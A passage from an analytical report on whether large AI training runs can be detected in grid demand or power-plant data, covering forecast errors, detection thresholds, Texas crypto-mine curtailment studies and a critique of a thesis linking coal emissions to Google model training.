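| New England (Nikseresht) | 2008–2016 | 1.56% | 338 MW |
| Eight New England zones, average (Nikseresht) | 2016 | 2.30% | 55 MW |
| Individual utilities, best model (*Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*) | not given | 4.21% | 105 MW |

Percentage errors are larger in small areas because there are fewer separate errors to cancel each other out, but they grow much more slowly than the areas shrink. An average New England zone has one-eighth of the region's demand and about one-sixth of its RMSE. A campus of a given size is therefore far easier to detect in a zone's data than in the whole region's.

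### Why a forecast error is only a stand-in for the residual

Part of a day-ahead error comes from the weather forecast. On seven days in July 2026, PJM's forecast for the peak hour was off by more than 3%, and Smoker and Kimmel attribute all seven errors to weather that differed from the forecast, including smoke on two of the days. An analyst working afterward can remove much of this error by using the actual temperature. ERCOT's *Load Forecast* page separates weather error from model error by also publishing a "backcast", for which ERCOT reruns its forecasting model with the actual weather and compares the result with actual demand. The backcast error is much closer to the residual than the day-ahead error is.

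Operators' forecasts, however, usually take account of recent demand, so when a new campus opens, they are too low for a few days and then adjust. This adjustment hides the step in demand, so a detection model has to leave out recent demand, which makes its errors larger. The table's figures for New England and PJM come from a model that used actual temperatures but also corrected its predictions using its latest errors. When Nikseresht removed that correction, the average error rose from 2.13% to 3.50% in PJM and, over four test years, from 1.53% to 2.36% in New England. For PJM, 3.5% is about 3.1 GW.

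Those errors overstate the noise somewhat, because Nikseresht fitted the model once a year and used it to predict the year ahead. An analyst studying a past event can fit the model to data from both before and after it, which gives smaller residuals. The regression then has to include a term for the step, or the weather and trend terms will absorb part of it.

The published errors suggest a σ of roughly 2 to 3% of demand for large areas and somewhat more for small ones. An analyst would still have to measure σ for the area in question, and it can change. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found that hourly forecast errors were highly non-stationary, meaning that their average and typical size varied over time. Some residuals are unrelated to weather. Butler, in *Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, describes a separate ERCOT forecast for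 large flexible loads, mostly crypto mines, which can cut their consumption sharply between June and September.

### How many independent observations a month contains

If demand is 500 MW above the prediction at 2 p.m., it will probably still be well above it at 3 p.m., because whatever the model missed, such as thick cloud or a local holiday, is usually still there. Statisticians call this autocorrelation and measure it with ρ, the correlation between one hour's residual and the next. When ρ is high, each new hour adds little information about the average level of demand. If the correlation fades by the same factor each hour, n hours carry about as much information as

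n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent observations. With ρ = 0.95, it takes 39 hours to gain one, so the 720 hours in a 30-day month are worth only about 18. An analyst who treated all 720 as independent would underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of √39, or about six.

This mistake is common in studies of energy savings. *Evaluation of methods to assess the uncertainty in estimated energy savings* tested standard methods on 69 commercial buildings and found that they tended to understate the uncertainty, especially in hourly models. SBW Consulting's *Uncertainty Approaches and Analyses for Regression Models and ECAM* (2017) warns against relying on simple corrections like the formula above for hourly data, because an hour's energy use can also be correlated with use at the same hour a day or a week earlier.

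The value of 0.95 is illustrative, but Nikseresht's results allow a rough check. If hourly residuals followed the simple pattern with ρ = 0.95, the correlation between successive daily averages would be about 0.48. Nikseresht estimated a day-to-day parameter of 0.50 for New England, plus some longer-lasting persistence. A ρ of 0.95 is therefore plausible and perhaps slightly too low.

### The minimum detectable step

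The minimum detectable step is the smallest lasting change in demand that a test would reliably find at a stated false-alarm rate:

minimum step = (z for false alarms + z for power) × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the effective numbers of observations before and after the date, and σ is the standard deviation of the hourly residual. The remaining factor depends on the chosen false-alarm rate and power. For a test at a single known date, a false-alarm rate of 5% requires z = 1.64. Power is the chance of detecting a real step, and 80% power adds 0.84. An analyst who searches many dates needs a much stricter threshold, and z = 4 is a reasonable choice.

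The following case is illustrative. An area averages 20 GW, its residual has a σ of 500 MW and a ρ of 0.95, and the analyst compares 30 days on each side of the date:

- effective observations on each side: 720 × 0.05/1.95 ≈ 18.5
- standard error of the change: 500 × √(1/18.5 + 1/18.5) ≈ 165 MW
- minimum step when the date is known: (1.64 + 0.84) × 165 ≈ 410 MW
- minimum step when searching many dates: (4 + 0.84) × 165 ≈ 800 MW

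In a second illustrative case, a zone averages 2 GW and has a σ of 60 MW, with everything else the same. The standard error is about 20 MW, and the minimum steps are about 50 MW and 95 MW. The assumed σ is close to the average RMSE of 55 MW that Nikseresht found across New England's eight zones, which average roughly 1.8 GW each.

The minimum step is proportional to σ, so halving the model's error halves it. The effect of ρ is less obvious, so the next table shows the 20 GW case recalculated for other values.

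| ρ | Effective observations in 30 days | Minimum step, known date | Minimum step, many dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 65 MW | 130 MW |
| 0.80 | 80 | 200 MW | 380 MW |
| 0.90 | 38 | 290 MW | 560 MW |
| 0.95 | 18 | 410 MW | 800 MW |
| 0.98 | 7 | 650 MW | 1,270 MW |

The minimum step more than doubles as ρ rises from 0.90 to 0.98. An analyst can rarely estimate ρ precisely enough to distinguish values in this range, and a single number simplifies a more complicated pattern. A more dependable approach is to run the same before-and-after comparison at many past dates when no large load is known to have started. The spread of those results measures the standard error directly, without a formula for autocorrelation.

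### Why longer windows stop helping

In the formula, lengthening the windows from 30 to 120 days halves the minimum step. In practice, much of that gain disappears, partly because demand grows for other reasons. Potomac Economics reports that average demand in ERCOT's West zone rose from 9,541 MW in August 2024 to 10,735 MW in August 2025, or about 100 MW a month. The centers of two adjacent 30-day windows are a month apart, so growth at that rate would add about 100 MW to the apparent step. With 120-day windows, it would add about 400 MW.

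The analyst can include a straight-line trend in the model, but over a limited period a rising trend and a step look very similar. If the step is in the middle of the period, adding a trend doubles the standard error. The minimum steps in the 20 GW case would then be about 820 MW and 1,600 MW. A longer history helps to estimate the trend only if growth followed a straight line.

Demand also often grows in steps, as factories and other data centers open, and a longer window is more likely to include one of these steps. An analyst could subtract the demand of these sites if hourly data on it were public, but even PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026) has no historical data on large loads for many zones, including those of Allegheny Power, Dayton and PECO.

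Averaging over more days helps even less than the formula suggests because correlations in the residual fade very slowly. Nikseresht found this "long memory" in both systems. At the strength estimated for PJM, quadrupling the length of an already long window would cut the standard error by about a third instead of half.

The model can also go out of date as customers change their equipment and habits. Nikseresht dated one such change in New England to September 2008, around the collapse of Lehman Brothers, when the response of demand to hot weather fell by 328 MW per degree Celsius. A 30-day comparison across such a change could show a large step in summer and almost none in winter. The length of the run also limits the window, because a 100-day run raises demand for at most 100 days.

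### Searching many dates and areas

A single test at a known date with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. An analyst who ran that test every month on 56 balancing authorities would expect about 34 false alarms a year, some of them showing a larger change in demand than a real training run would cause.

If residuals were normally distributed, raising z to 4 would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 3 in 100,000 per test. An analyst could then test one area every day for about four years with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. Testing 56 areas every day for a year at the same overall risk would require z ≈ 4.6, which would raise the minimum step in the 20 GW case only from 800 to 890 MW.

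However, real residuals have more extreme values than a normal distribution, and choosing a higher z does not make storms or reporting errors less likely. Nikseresht ran an automatic detector on nine years of New England data and got 11 alarms. Eight fell within days of a documented event, mostly storms that cut power or halted activity. These eight often came in pairs, one for the drop in demand and one for the recovery. A search for training runs would have to check every alarm against records of storms, holidays, boundary changes and data corrections.

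Ignoring persistence makes the problem much worse. In Nikseresht's simulations of strongly persistent series with no steps, a standard method found 3.3 steps on average, while a method that allowed for persistence found 0.1. On PJM data for 2017 to 2021, the standard method reported six breaks, the maximum allowed, and the other method reported one, in May 2019. The 95% confidence interval for that break extended three weeks on either side. An interval that wide would make it hard to match a change in demand to the start of a particular training run.

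An analyst trying to detect a run in progress must also wait for enough data. Nikseresht calculated this delay for a detector that raises a false alarm no more than once every five years on average. For a step as large as the ordinary unpredictable variation in daily demand, the delay was 16 days without long memory, 67 days with long memory of the strength estimated for PJM, and 350 days with stronger long memory, by which time most frontier runs would be over. Doubling the step cut the delays to 4, 8 and 14 days. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, PJM's demand fell by about 3.9 GW, but the detector did not raise its alarm until April 5, 2020, almost four weeks after the date to which it traced the drop.

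### Ramps that last for months

All these calculations assume that demand jumps within a day or so. A campus that brings its chips into service in stages produces a ramp instead. If its demand rises steadily by 500 MW over 180 days, two adjacent 30-day windows in the middle of the ramp would differ by only 500 × 30/180 ≈ 83 MW, well below the minimum step for the 20 GW area.

To capture the whole 500 MW, the analyst has to compare a month before the ramp with a month after it. The midpoints of those months are 210 days apart, so background growth of 100 MW a month would add about 700 MW, more than the campus. The seasons would also have changed, so the comparison would depend heavily on the weather model. An analyst with permits or satellite images showing when each hall opened could fit a ramp of the right shape, but from the demand data alone, a slow ramp is very hard to tell from ordinary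 growth.

### Nights, mild seasons and neighboring areas

Using only night-time demand is a simple way to reduce the noise, since most offices are closed and there is no sunshine to complicate the estimates. This discards most of the data but little information, because neighboring hours are so similar. With ρ = 0.95, using six consecutive hours a night instead of all 24 raises the standard error by only about 3%. If σ were 20% lower at night, the minimum step would fall by about 17%, from 410 to 340 MW in the 20 GW case with a known date. There is little evidence that σ is that much lower at night. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* reports only a slight decline in error toward the end of the day, which it attributes to stable night-time demand. Demand on winter nights can also be hard to predict where many homes have electric heating. Grid Status' *ERCOT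 is on a hot streak during a cold winter* describes a record peak at 8 a.m. that was several gigawatts below the day-ahead forecast.

Mild seasons make detection easier only some of the time. PJM's error in October 2025 was about 36% lower than in July 2026, and a similar reduction in σ would lower the 410 MW threshold to about 260 MW. But the error in March 2026 was higher than in July and almost the same as in December. Spring and fall have sudden changes between heating and cooling weather. The analyst also cannot choose when a developer starts a run.

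Comparing an area with its neighbors removes errors they share, such as the effect of unusual humidity across a whole region. This helps more when the areas' residuals are more strongly correlated. In Nikseresht's New England results, the eight zones' RMSEs add up to 437 MW, which would be the whole system's RMSE if the zones' errors were perfectly correlated. If the errors were independent, it would be 172 MW. The actual figure of 338 MW implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between zones, although this estimate is rough because the zone and system figures cover different years.

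At that correlation, subtracting one neighbor's residual from another's gives no improvement, because the neighbor adds as much noise as it removes. Weighting the neighbor by regression lowers σ by about 13%. Using all seven neighbors lowers it by about 25%, which would reduce the threshold in the 20 GW case from 800 MW to 600 MW. The neighbors must also have no new campuses of their own and take on no work displaced by the run.

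### The thresholds beside real areas and runs

The next table gives results from the same method for some of the areas described earlier, assuming ρ = 0.95, 30 days on each side, and a σ of 2.5% of average demand, or 3% for the 2 GW zone.

| Area | Average demand | Minimum step, known date | Minimum step, many dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 92.6 GW | 1,900 MW | 3,700 MW |
| ERCOT | 55.7 GW | 1,140 MW | 2,200 MW |
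| ERCOT North zone | 17.4 GW | 360 MW | 690 MW |
| ERCOT West zone | 9.9 GW | 200 MW | 390 MW |
| Illustrative small zone | 2 GW | 50 MW | 95 MW |

The West zone's steady demand may lower its thresholds, and its rapid growth may raise them.

The largest runs of 2025, at 100 to 150 MW, would be too small to find in any of these areas except the 2 GW zone. The largest runs in December 2026 were extrapolated to draw 370 to 760 MW. If such a run were the first job on new chips, an analyst who knew its start date could find it in the West or North zone. An analyst who had to search for the date could find runs across most of that range in the West zone, but only those at the top of it in the North zone. None of these runs would be detectable in the total for PJM or ERCOT.

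If the chips had been mostly busy before the run and demand rose by only a fifth of the run's power, the change would be about 75 to 150 MW. That is below every threshold in the table except those for the 2 GW zone. Memphis's local utility serves an area of about that size, where the 150 MW Colossus cluster would have exceeded both thresholds. The federal survey counts Memphis in the Tennessee Valley Authority's area, where even an analyst who knew the date would need a step two or three times as large as Colossus.

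## What did the tracing of crypto-mining curtailment in Texas rely on?

Researchers measured the curtailment (deliberate, temporary cuts in power use) of Texas cryptocurrency mines using records of the mines' own consumption, which they obtained from ERCOT. They used total demand mainly to work out when miners had a reason to cut. The mines, which run specialized computers to earn Bitcoin, often switch off together when electricity is expensive or the whole grid nears a peak. This makes a search of demand data easier, because the analyst knows which hours to examine.

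### Why mines switch off

A mining computer is worth running as long as the Bitcoin it earns is worth more than the electricity it uses. Miners track their income with the hashprice, the expected daily revenue from one unit of computing power (a terahash per second, or TH/s). Suppose the hashprice is $0.15 and a machine draws 30 W for each TH/s. It uses 0.72 kWh a day to earn $0.15, so its break-even electricity price is:

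$0.15 ÷ 0.72 kWh ≈ $0.208 per kWh, or $208 per MWh

An older machine that draws 60 W for the same work breaks even at $104 per MWh. As the power price rises, miners switch off their least efficient machines first, so a region's mining load falls in stages.

High prices alone would give an analyst few hours to examine. A forecast in EIA's *Data centers and cryptocurrency mining in Texas drive strong power demand growth* (2024) assumed that large flexible customers would cut part of their demand whenever the wholesale price passed $100 per MWh. In the base case for 2025, the price passed that level in only 10 hours.

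Transmission charges give miners a reason to switch off much more often. A coincident-peak charge is a fee for using transmission lines, based on a customer's demand when demand on the whole grid peaks. Texas uses the 15-minute interval with the highest grid demand in each of June, July, August and September, so the charge is known as 4CP, for "four coincident peaks". A large customer's average demand in those four intervals determines its transmission charge for the following year.

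TheEnergyMag's *Texas' Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT* (2026) puts the full charge at about $50,000 a year for each megawatt. That is $12,500 for each of the four intervals. A one-megawatt load uses a quarter of a megawatt-hour in 15 minutes, so running through a peak costs the equivalent of $50,000 per MWh.

The ordinary power price can be low when demand peaks. When ERCOT's demand reached its 2025 high of around 84 GW, power cost only about $25 per MWh, according to TheEnergyMag. Solar farms now generate a lot of power in the late afternoon, and prices tend to rise later, as the sun sets. In 2025, the four peaks came at 5:00 p.m. on June 19, July 30 and August 18, and at 5:30 p.m. on September 4. A miner who watched only the price might have kept running through them.

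ERCOT can identify the official interval only after the month ends, when it has final meter data and can subtract the power that batteries used for charging. Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* reports that 78% of the official intervals from 2016 through 2023 matched the highest demand in the live data, but in June 2024 the official interval ranked 33rd by live demand.

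Miners therefore switch off on many afternoons that turn out not to be peaks. Butler explains that when ERCOT forecasts their behavior, it treats the 11 highest-demand days in a month as possible peaks, because it has to predict when customers think a peak will occur. If a mine switched off for three hours on 11 days in each of the four months, it would lose 132 hours of mining. At an illustrative profit of $50 per MWh, that would cost $6,600 per megawatt and save about $50,000.

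These incentives may soon change. A 2025 state law requires the Texas utility regulator to revise its transmission charges by the end of 2026. In July, the regulator proposed basing them on twelve 30-minute peaks, one in each month (Public Utility Commission of Texas, 2026, *Proposal for Publication of Amendments to §25.192 and §25.193 and New §25.252*). Miners would then have a reason to switch off in every season, and an analyst could look for cuts on mild days as well as hot ones.

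### The mines of one zone

*An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets* (Majumder, Aravena and Xie, 2024) analyzes the hourly consumption of large mining firms in one ERCOT load zone over about seven months of 2022. The table compares this consumption with demand across the whole system.

| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mining firms in one load zone | 371 MW | 71 MW |
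| ERCOT system | 50,218 MW | 11,168 MW |

The system's demand varied about 158 times as much as the mines' did. If every mine in the zone had switched off at once, total demand would have fallen by about 0.7%.

The tracing relied on a series of electricity consumption by crypto mines that was already separate in ERCOT's data, so the researchers did not have to find the mines in a larger total. The series includes a small amount of consumption by other firms. It was not public, but the researchers describe it as available on request.

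That separation made the mines' behavior easy to see. On summer days, system demand rose with temperature (correlation 0.89), while mining load tended to fall (correlation −0.40). Between 3 and 7 p.m. in summer, mining load also fell as day-ahead power prices rose. The mines' daily energy use was not significantly correlated with short-term movements in the Bitcoin price.

High prices and high demand often occur together, so Majumder and colleagues looked for months when they did not. Day-ahead prices were fairly low in June and September 2022, yet miners cut their electricity use as sharply as in July. The researchers concluded that the miners were avoiding 4CP charges. At the rates used in the study, a 500 MW mine that ran through all four peaks would owe $29.8 million in these charges for the year. In June and September, afternoon mining load was lower when system demand had been high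 at the same hour the day before, so miners may have used one day's demand to judge whether the next day's could set the peak.

Even with the mines' own data, the size of the cuts was hard to predict. The summer model had an average percentage error of 64%, probably in part because an error of a few megawatts becomes a large percentage when a mine has almost shut down.

*High Resolution Modeling and Analysis of Cryptocurrency Mining's Impact on Power Grids* (Menati, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) used even more detailed records. ERCOT gave the researchers readings taken every five minutes at twenty large flexible loads, a category for sites of at least 75 MW that consists mostly of mines. Outsiders can now examine some mining load directly, but only because ERCOT let the researchers publish hourly totals by county.

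The correlation between mining load and system load also depended heavily on the choice of hours. It was −0.76 from July 7 to 21, 2022, during the summer peak, but only 0.07 from January 2021 to October 2022. An analyst who looked at the whole period without knowing about peak charges could easily have concluded that miners did not respond to grid conditions.

### How deep the cuts were

The most detailed estimates, in *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (Majumder, 2026), relied on confidential hourly totals for large flexible loads in ERCOT's West, North and South load zones. ERCOT supplied the totals under a data-use agreement. They covered different parts of 2021 and 2022, with 29,635 hourly observations in all.

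Majumder first used ERCOT's total demand from 2015 to 2020 to find the hours in which a peak was likely. Nearly all were between noon and 7 p.m. Central Standard Time, from June through September. Majumder then compared mining load in those hours with mining load at other times, adjusting for weather, the calendar and differences between zones. Because the mines were expanding quickly, the model also included the highest load each zone's mines had previously reached outside the summer afternoons.

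Mining load in the summer-afternoon window was about 9% lower than expected in 2021 and about 39% lower in 2022. These figures average every hour in that window, including many on days when nobody expected a peak, so the cuts on the most important afternoons were deeper. Changes in power prices and mining revenue explain only part of the difference between the years, since a version of the model that accounts for both still gives an additional cut of about 23% in 2022.

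The miners responded less when mining was more profitable. When the hashprice was at the 25th percentile, a 1% rise in the power price reduced mining load by about 0.5%. At the median hashprice the reduction was about 0.3%, and at the 75th percentile it was close to zero.

Their response to possible peaks followed the same pattern. With the power price held constant and a hashprice of $0.15, Majumder's model gives a mining load about 56% lower at the month's highest summer-afternoon demand than at its lowest. At a hashprice of $0.25, the load is about 41% lower. As a check, Majumder repeated the analysis for summer nights and other seasons, when there are no peak charges to avoid, and the pattern disappeared.

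An analyst therefore can't assume a mine will always cut its demand by the same amount. If demand in a zone didn't dip on a likely peak day, the zone might contain no mines, or its mines might be earning too much to stop.

### How ERCOT keeps track of large customers

ERCOT can supply such data because it monitors large customers separately. According to Butler, ERCOT had observed demand of 3,700 MW from crypto mines, 1,400 MW from data centers, 6,200 MW from large industry and 6,800 MW from oil and gas by February 2025. ERCOT's forecasting system for large flexible loads produces a new two-hour forecast every five minutes.

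Even ERCOT's data has a large gap. Butler's list includes almost 24,000 MW of "unknown" demand in areas served by city utilities and cooperatives that have stayed out of the state's competitive retail market. The July proposal from the Public Utility Commission of Texas would require those utilities to give ERCOT meter data for each large customer. ERCOT would have much less need for that data if it could identify the customers from total demand.

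For its forecast of Texas demand, EIA also relied on ERCOT's records of how much large flexible load had approval to connect. EIA assumed that these customers would use 65% of their approved capacity, as they had in the past.

### Winter Storm Fern

It is hard to tell from total demand which customers have cut their use, even when the cut is very large. Winter Storm Fern, which affected Texas from January 23 to 26, 2026, is an example. ERCOT had forecast that demand could reach about 84,500 MW if no customers reduced their use, but actual demand on January 26 and 27 was well below that. ERCOT (2026) later estimated how much each type of large customer had cut.

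| Type of customer | Estimated cut | Share of the listed cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas operations | 4,200 MW | 47% |
| Cryptocurrency mines | 4,100 MW | 46% |
| Steel manufacturing | 420 MW | 5% |
| Data centers | 170 MW | 2% |
| Hydrogen and electrofuel plants | 75 MW | 1% |

The cuts total 8,965 MW. ERCOT added them back to the Monday morning peak and got 84,558 MW, which implies an actual peak of about 75,600 MW. An outsider with only the forecast and the actual demand would have seen a gap of about 8,900 MW.

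That gap is more than ten times the power of the largest training runs, but it could have had many causes. Total demand would have been almost the same if miners had kept running and the forecast had been about 5% too high, or if oil and gas operators had cut twice as much and miners had cut nothing. The hourly pattern would not have revealed the cause either, because the cuts overlapped in time.

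Zonal data would have narrowed the possible sources of a drop in demand only a little. Ward County, one of the counties in the data from Menati and colleagues, has large crypto mines and lies in the oil-producing Permian Basin, so cuts by the mines and by the oil fields would appear in the same regional series.

ERCOT also had no figures for the effect of school closures and other business shutdowns, which must have lowered demand further. If they lowered it by 1,000 MW, demand without any cuts would have been about 85,600 MW, and the forecast would have been about 1,000 MW too low. The close match between 84,558 and 84,500 MW is therefore partly luck. ERCOT was still studying the difference between its forecast and actual demand when it published these estimates.

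### Could total demand have shown the mining cuts?

No published study appears to have identified mining curtailment from total zonal demand alone, though it may be possible. The cuts are frequent enough that an analyst could average many of them, so random noise might not be the main obstacle.

Consider a zone whose hourly residual has a standard deviation of 250 MW and an hour-to-hour correlation of 0.95, the values assumed earlier for ERCOT's West zone. An afternoon cut lasts only a few hours, so the analyst can compare demand during the cut with demand four hours before it. The standard deviation of that comparison is:

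250 × √(2 × (1 − 0.95⁴)) ≈ 152 MW

Averaging over 44 independent afternoons reduces the error to about 23 MW. A 39% cut in a mining load of 371 MW would be about 145 MW, or about six times that error. A cut of this size should therefore be detectable over a summer, though not on a single afternoon.

Other changes in demand on hot afternoons are a harder problem, because averaging doesn't remove them. Miners are most likely to switch off when temperatures are highest. If an analyst fits a weather model to several summers of demand, the fitted effect of extreme heat will include the miners' cuts, and the residual will show little or nothing. Factories also cut demand to avoid the same transmission charges, so some of any remaining dip would be theirs.

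Battery charging also complicates the comparison, because a change in when batteries charge could easily be larger than the cut by one zone's mines. Charging across ERCOT was at or below 600 MW in 90% of intervals in the first two weeks of June 2024, and at or below 1,600 MW in 90% of intervals a year later, according to Grid Status.

A weekend in 2024 offers a possible test. Operators of large flexible loads thought demand had already peaked for the month on Thursday, June 27, so nearly all of the largest loads kept running on Sunday, June 30. The official peak came at 5:45 that afternoon. After subtracting battery charging, demand was 230 MW higher than on Thursday, and a few Bitcoin mines in Texas were large enough on their own to have changed which day set the peak.

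Grid Status identified the miners' mistake from data on individual controllable loads, which are customers registered to adjust their demand in ERCOT's market. Thursday and Sunday were both hot and had similar peaks in total demand. The cuts that were present on Thursday and missing on Sunday would be hard to find in that total, because batteries were charging at more than 500 MW on Thursday and only 63 MW on Sunday, and offices and factories use different amounts of power on weekends.

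### How a training run differs

The mines are an easier target than a training run in almost every respect.

| | Mining curtailment in Texas | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Change in demand | A deep cut that usually ends the same day | A plateau that lasts weeks or months |
| Opportunities to observe it | Dozens of afternoons each summer | One start and one end |
| Timing | Follows public prices and demand forecasts | The developer chooses it privately |
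| Data that revealed it | ERCOT's records of large customers | An outsider usually has only total demand |

An analyst looking for cuts in crypto mining can list the likely hours in advance and then check whether demand fell, which guards against picking out chance dips afterward. Training runs don't follow a predictable schedule, so unless the developer reveals the date, the analyst has to search many dates and use a higher detection threshold to account for chance changes in demand.

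Comparing hours within the same day also fails for a training run. A mine that switches off at 3 p.m. can be back at full power by 8 p.m., so demand earlier in the day shows what to expect without the cut. A training run's demand stays level throughout the day, so the analyst has to compare different weeks.

A training run is also unlikely to switch off at summer peaks as a mine does. If 100,000 H100s draw 125 MW, each megawatt supports about 800 chips. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, stopping for the 132 hours in the earlier example would cost about $211,000 per megawatt, compared with $6,600 for the miner. That is four times the transmission charge it would avoid.

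The storm figures fit this calculation. Data centers cut 170 MW during Fern. ERCOT had observed 1,400 MW of data-center demand a year earlier, so unless that demand had since shrunk, they cut at most about 12% of their load.

Some AI work may become more flexible. In August 2026, a single processor doing inference cut its power to about a quarter of normal in response to a 4CP signal, according to Hashrate Index's *An AI GPU Just Responded to an ERCOT 4CP Signal* (2026). A large training run would be harder to slow down, because slowing some of its chips can hold up all the others.

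## Have known training runs been found in grid data?

Two studies from 2026 report that AI activity changed the output of nearby power plants. Both started with dates and places where a developer was believed to have trained or released a model, then looked for an effect. Neither searched for an unknown run. Both measured fossil-fuel plants rather than an area's total demand, because extra demand usually makes some plant burn more fuel.

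Neither study gives convincing evidence of a training run, even though both had dates and places to start from. In the first, the reported effect is about a hundred times larger than the chips involved could have caused. In the second, the increase attributed to training could come from a single unusually low month in the baseline.

### How the comparisons work

Suppose the power plants near a data center generate 300 MW on average before a training run and 380 MW during it. The run might have caused the 80 MW increase, but so might cold weather. Over the same period, average generation at plants far from the data center rises from 300 to 350 MW. The analyst subtracts this 50 MW increase and attributes the remaining 30 MW to the run. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

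The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the run, which economists call parallel trends. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, so they check whether the groups moved together before the run. That check can't rule out a coincidence. If a nearby plant returns from repairs in the month the run starts, the method attributes all of that plant's output to the run.

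A synthetic control is a better-matched comparison group. The analyst gives each distant plant a weight, perhaps 60% for one and 40% for another, so that the blend follows the nearby plants as closely as possible before the run. Synthetic difference-in-differences combines the two ideas:

effect in a month = gap between the nearby plants and the blend in that month − weighted average of the same gap beforehand

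If the nearby plants were 20 MW above the blend before the run and 50 MW above it during the run, the estimated effect is again 30 MW.

### Coal plants in Oklahoma and Iowa

In *The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Choi (2026) used this combined method on Google's models. The Oklahoma part covers GLaM and PaLM, two language models that Choi believes Google trained in Mayes County between November 2021 and February 2022. The Iowa part examines May to August 2023 for Gemini 1.0, which Choi believes Google trained partly in Council Bluffs.

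Choi inferred these dates from announcements and press reports. The evidence for Oklahoma is fairly good, because Google unveiled a very large cluster of the type of chip used to train PaLM there in May 2022, soon after announcing the model. The evidence for Iowa is weaker and consists mainly of the site's size, its high water use, and Google's statement in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training.

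The outcome data come from the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes hourly emissions and generation for large fossil-fuel plants. Choi needed to know which of those plants would respond to demand at each data center. Distance predicts this poorly, because power flows along whatever lines connect two places. The best measure would be how much the flow on each line changes when power moves between two points, but federal regulators refused Choi's request for the confidential grid data needed to calculate it.

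Choi used congestion prices instead. Wholesale electricity has a separate price at each of many points on the grid, called nodes, and part of that price reflects congestion. When a line reaches its limit, the operator has to run more expensive plants on the far side of it, and prices on the two sides diverge. Two nodes whose congestion prices rise and fall together are probably affected by the same bottlenecks, so Choi treated them as electrically close.

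Choi measured this closeness using principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce many related series to a few shared patterns. The analysis covered about two years of congestion prices from before each presumed run, and up to ten patterns explained roughly 80% of the variation. Each node had a list of weights showing how strongly it followed each pattern, and Choi scored the similarity between lists from −1 to 1. With two patterns, nodes weighted (3, 1) and (6, 2) would score 1 because their weights are in the same proportion, while nodes weighted (3, 1) and (−1, 3) would score 0.

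Choi classed plants as close if they scored at least 0.67 against the data center's node, and as distant if they scored between −0.1 and 0.1. Choi could then compare two close coal plants with 17 distant ones in Oklahoma, and three with 13 in Iowa. The close Oklahoma plants were on average about 40 km from the data center, which suggests the measure is reasonable.

However, a plant can share bottlenecks with a data center without supplying its extra power. Which plants supply it depends on which have spare capacity and what they cost to run. When no lines are congested, the extra power can come from almost anywhere in the market. Choi acknowledges that the closest plants may have little room to change their output and that somewhat more distant ones may make most of the adjustment.

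### The monthly estimates

Choi estimated the effect on carbon dioxide emissions both in thousands of tons and as a change in their natural logarithm, where an increase of 1 means multiplying emissions by about 2.7. The thesis gives standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, only for the logarithmic version.

| Month | Change in log CO2 (standard error) | Emissions multiplied by | Extra CO2 per plant, where significant |
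|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, November 2021 | 3.03 (1.68) | 21 | 151,000 tons |
| Oklahoma, December 2021 | 3.16 (1.25) | 24 | not significant |
| Oklahoma, January 2022 | 1.53 (1.22) | 4.6 | 114,000 tons |
| Oklahoma, February 2022 | 1.91 (1.34) | 6.8 | 130,000 tons |
| Iowa, May 2023 | 0.79 (0.75) | 2.2 | not significant |
| Iowa, June 2023 | 0.94 (0.36) | 2.5 | 105,000 tons |
| Iowa, July 2023 | 0.83 (0.51) | 2.3 | 160,000 tons |
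| Iowa, August 2023 | 0.79 (0.50) | 2.2 | not significant |

These estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for December 2021 runs from about 2 times normal emissions to about 270 times.

The two versions also differ on when the effect occurred in Oklahoma. It is significant at the 5% level only in December when measured in logarithms, but in every month studied except December when measured in tons. Choi attributes the December result to an overlap between the training of GLaM and PaLM, but the total in tons excludes December.

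Days when a plant was switched off probably explain some of the disagreement. Choi takes the logarithm of emissions plus one, so a day without generation counts as 0. If the unit is tons, a day with 5,000 tons of emissions counts as about 8.5. A plant that ran on 11 more days in a month would therefore raise its average by about 3, even if it ran no harder on the days it was on. The large logarithmic estimates may mostly reflect two plants that had often been idle and were now running.

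### Were the chips large enough to cause this?

Adding the three significant months for both Oklahoma plants gives 788,000 tons, which is the thesis's figure of about 0.8 million tons of extra carbon dioxide. Choi's summary data put those plants' emissions at about 1 ton per MWh, so the electricity involved is easy to estimate:

- extra generation: 788,000 tons ÷ 1 ton per MWh ≈ 788,000 MWh
- average power over the three months counted (2,136 hours): about 370 MW
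- average power if spread over all four months (2,880 hours): about 270 MW

Training PaLM drew about 2.6 MW and used about 3,500 MWh, including overhead, so the estimate is more than 200 times too large for PaLM alone. GLaM and other jobs may have run at the same site, but they don't account for the difference. According to Choi, the whole cluster had 9,000 chips. At PaLM's power per chip, it would have drawn less than 4 MW, and a cluster four times as large would have drawn about 15 MW. Drawing 370 MW would have required almost 900,000 chips.

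The Iowa estimate has the same problem to a lesser degree. The significant months total 794,000 tons from three plants. At those plants' emission rate of about 0.91 tons per MWh, that averages roughly 600 MW through June and July 2023. Choi considers 100 to 300 MW plausible for the entire Council Bluffs data center, which had been running since 2009, so a training run could have added only part of that.

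Choi checked that the plants could have generated enough power to produce the extra emissions, but the data center could not have consumed that much. If the coal plants really did generate that much more, nearly all of the extra power must have served other customers or replaced power from other plants.

The Iowa results also show roughly how large a load must be for this method to detect it. The June and July estimates in tons are significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level, which implies a standard error of about 250 to 430 MW for the three plants together. With the false-alarm rate and statistical power used earlier for a known date, the minimum detectable step would be about 600 to 1,100 MW, at least twice the most that Choi thinks the whole site drew.

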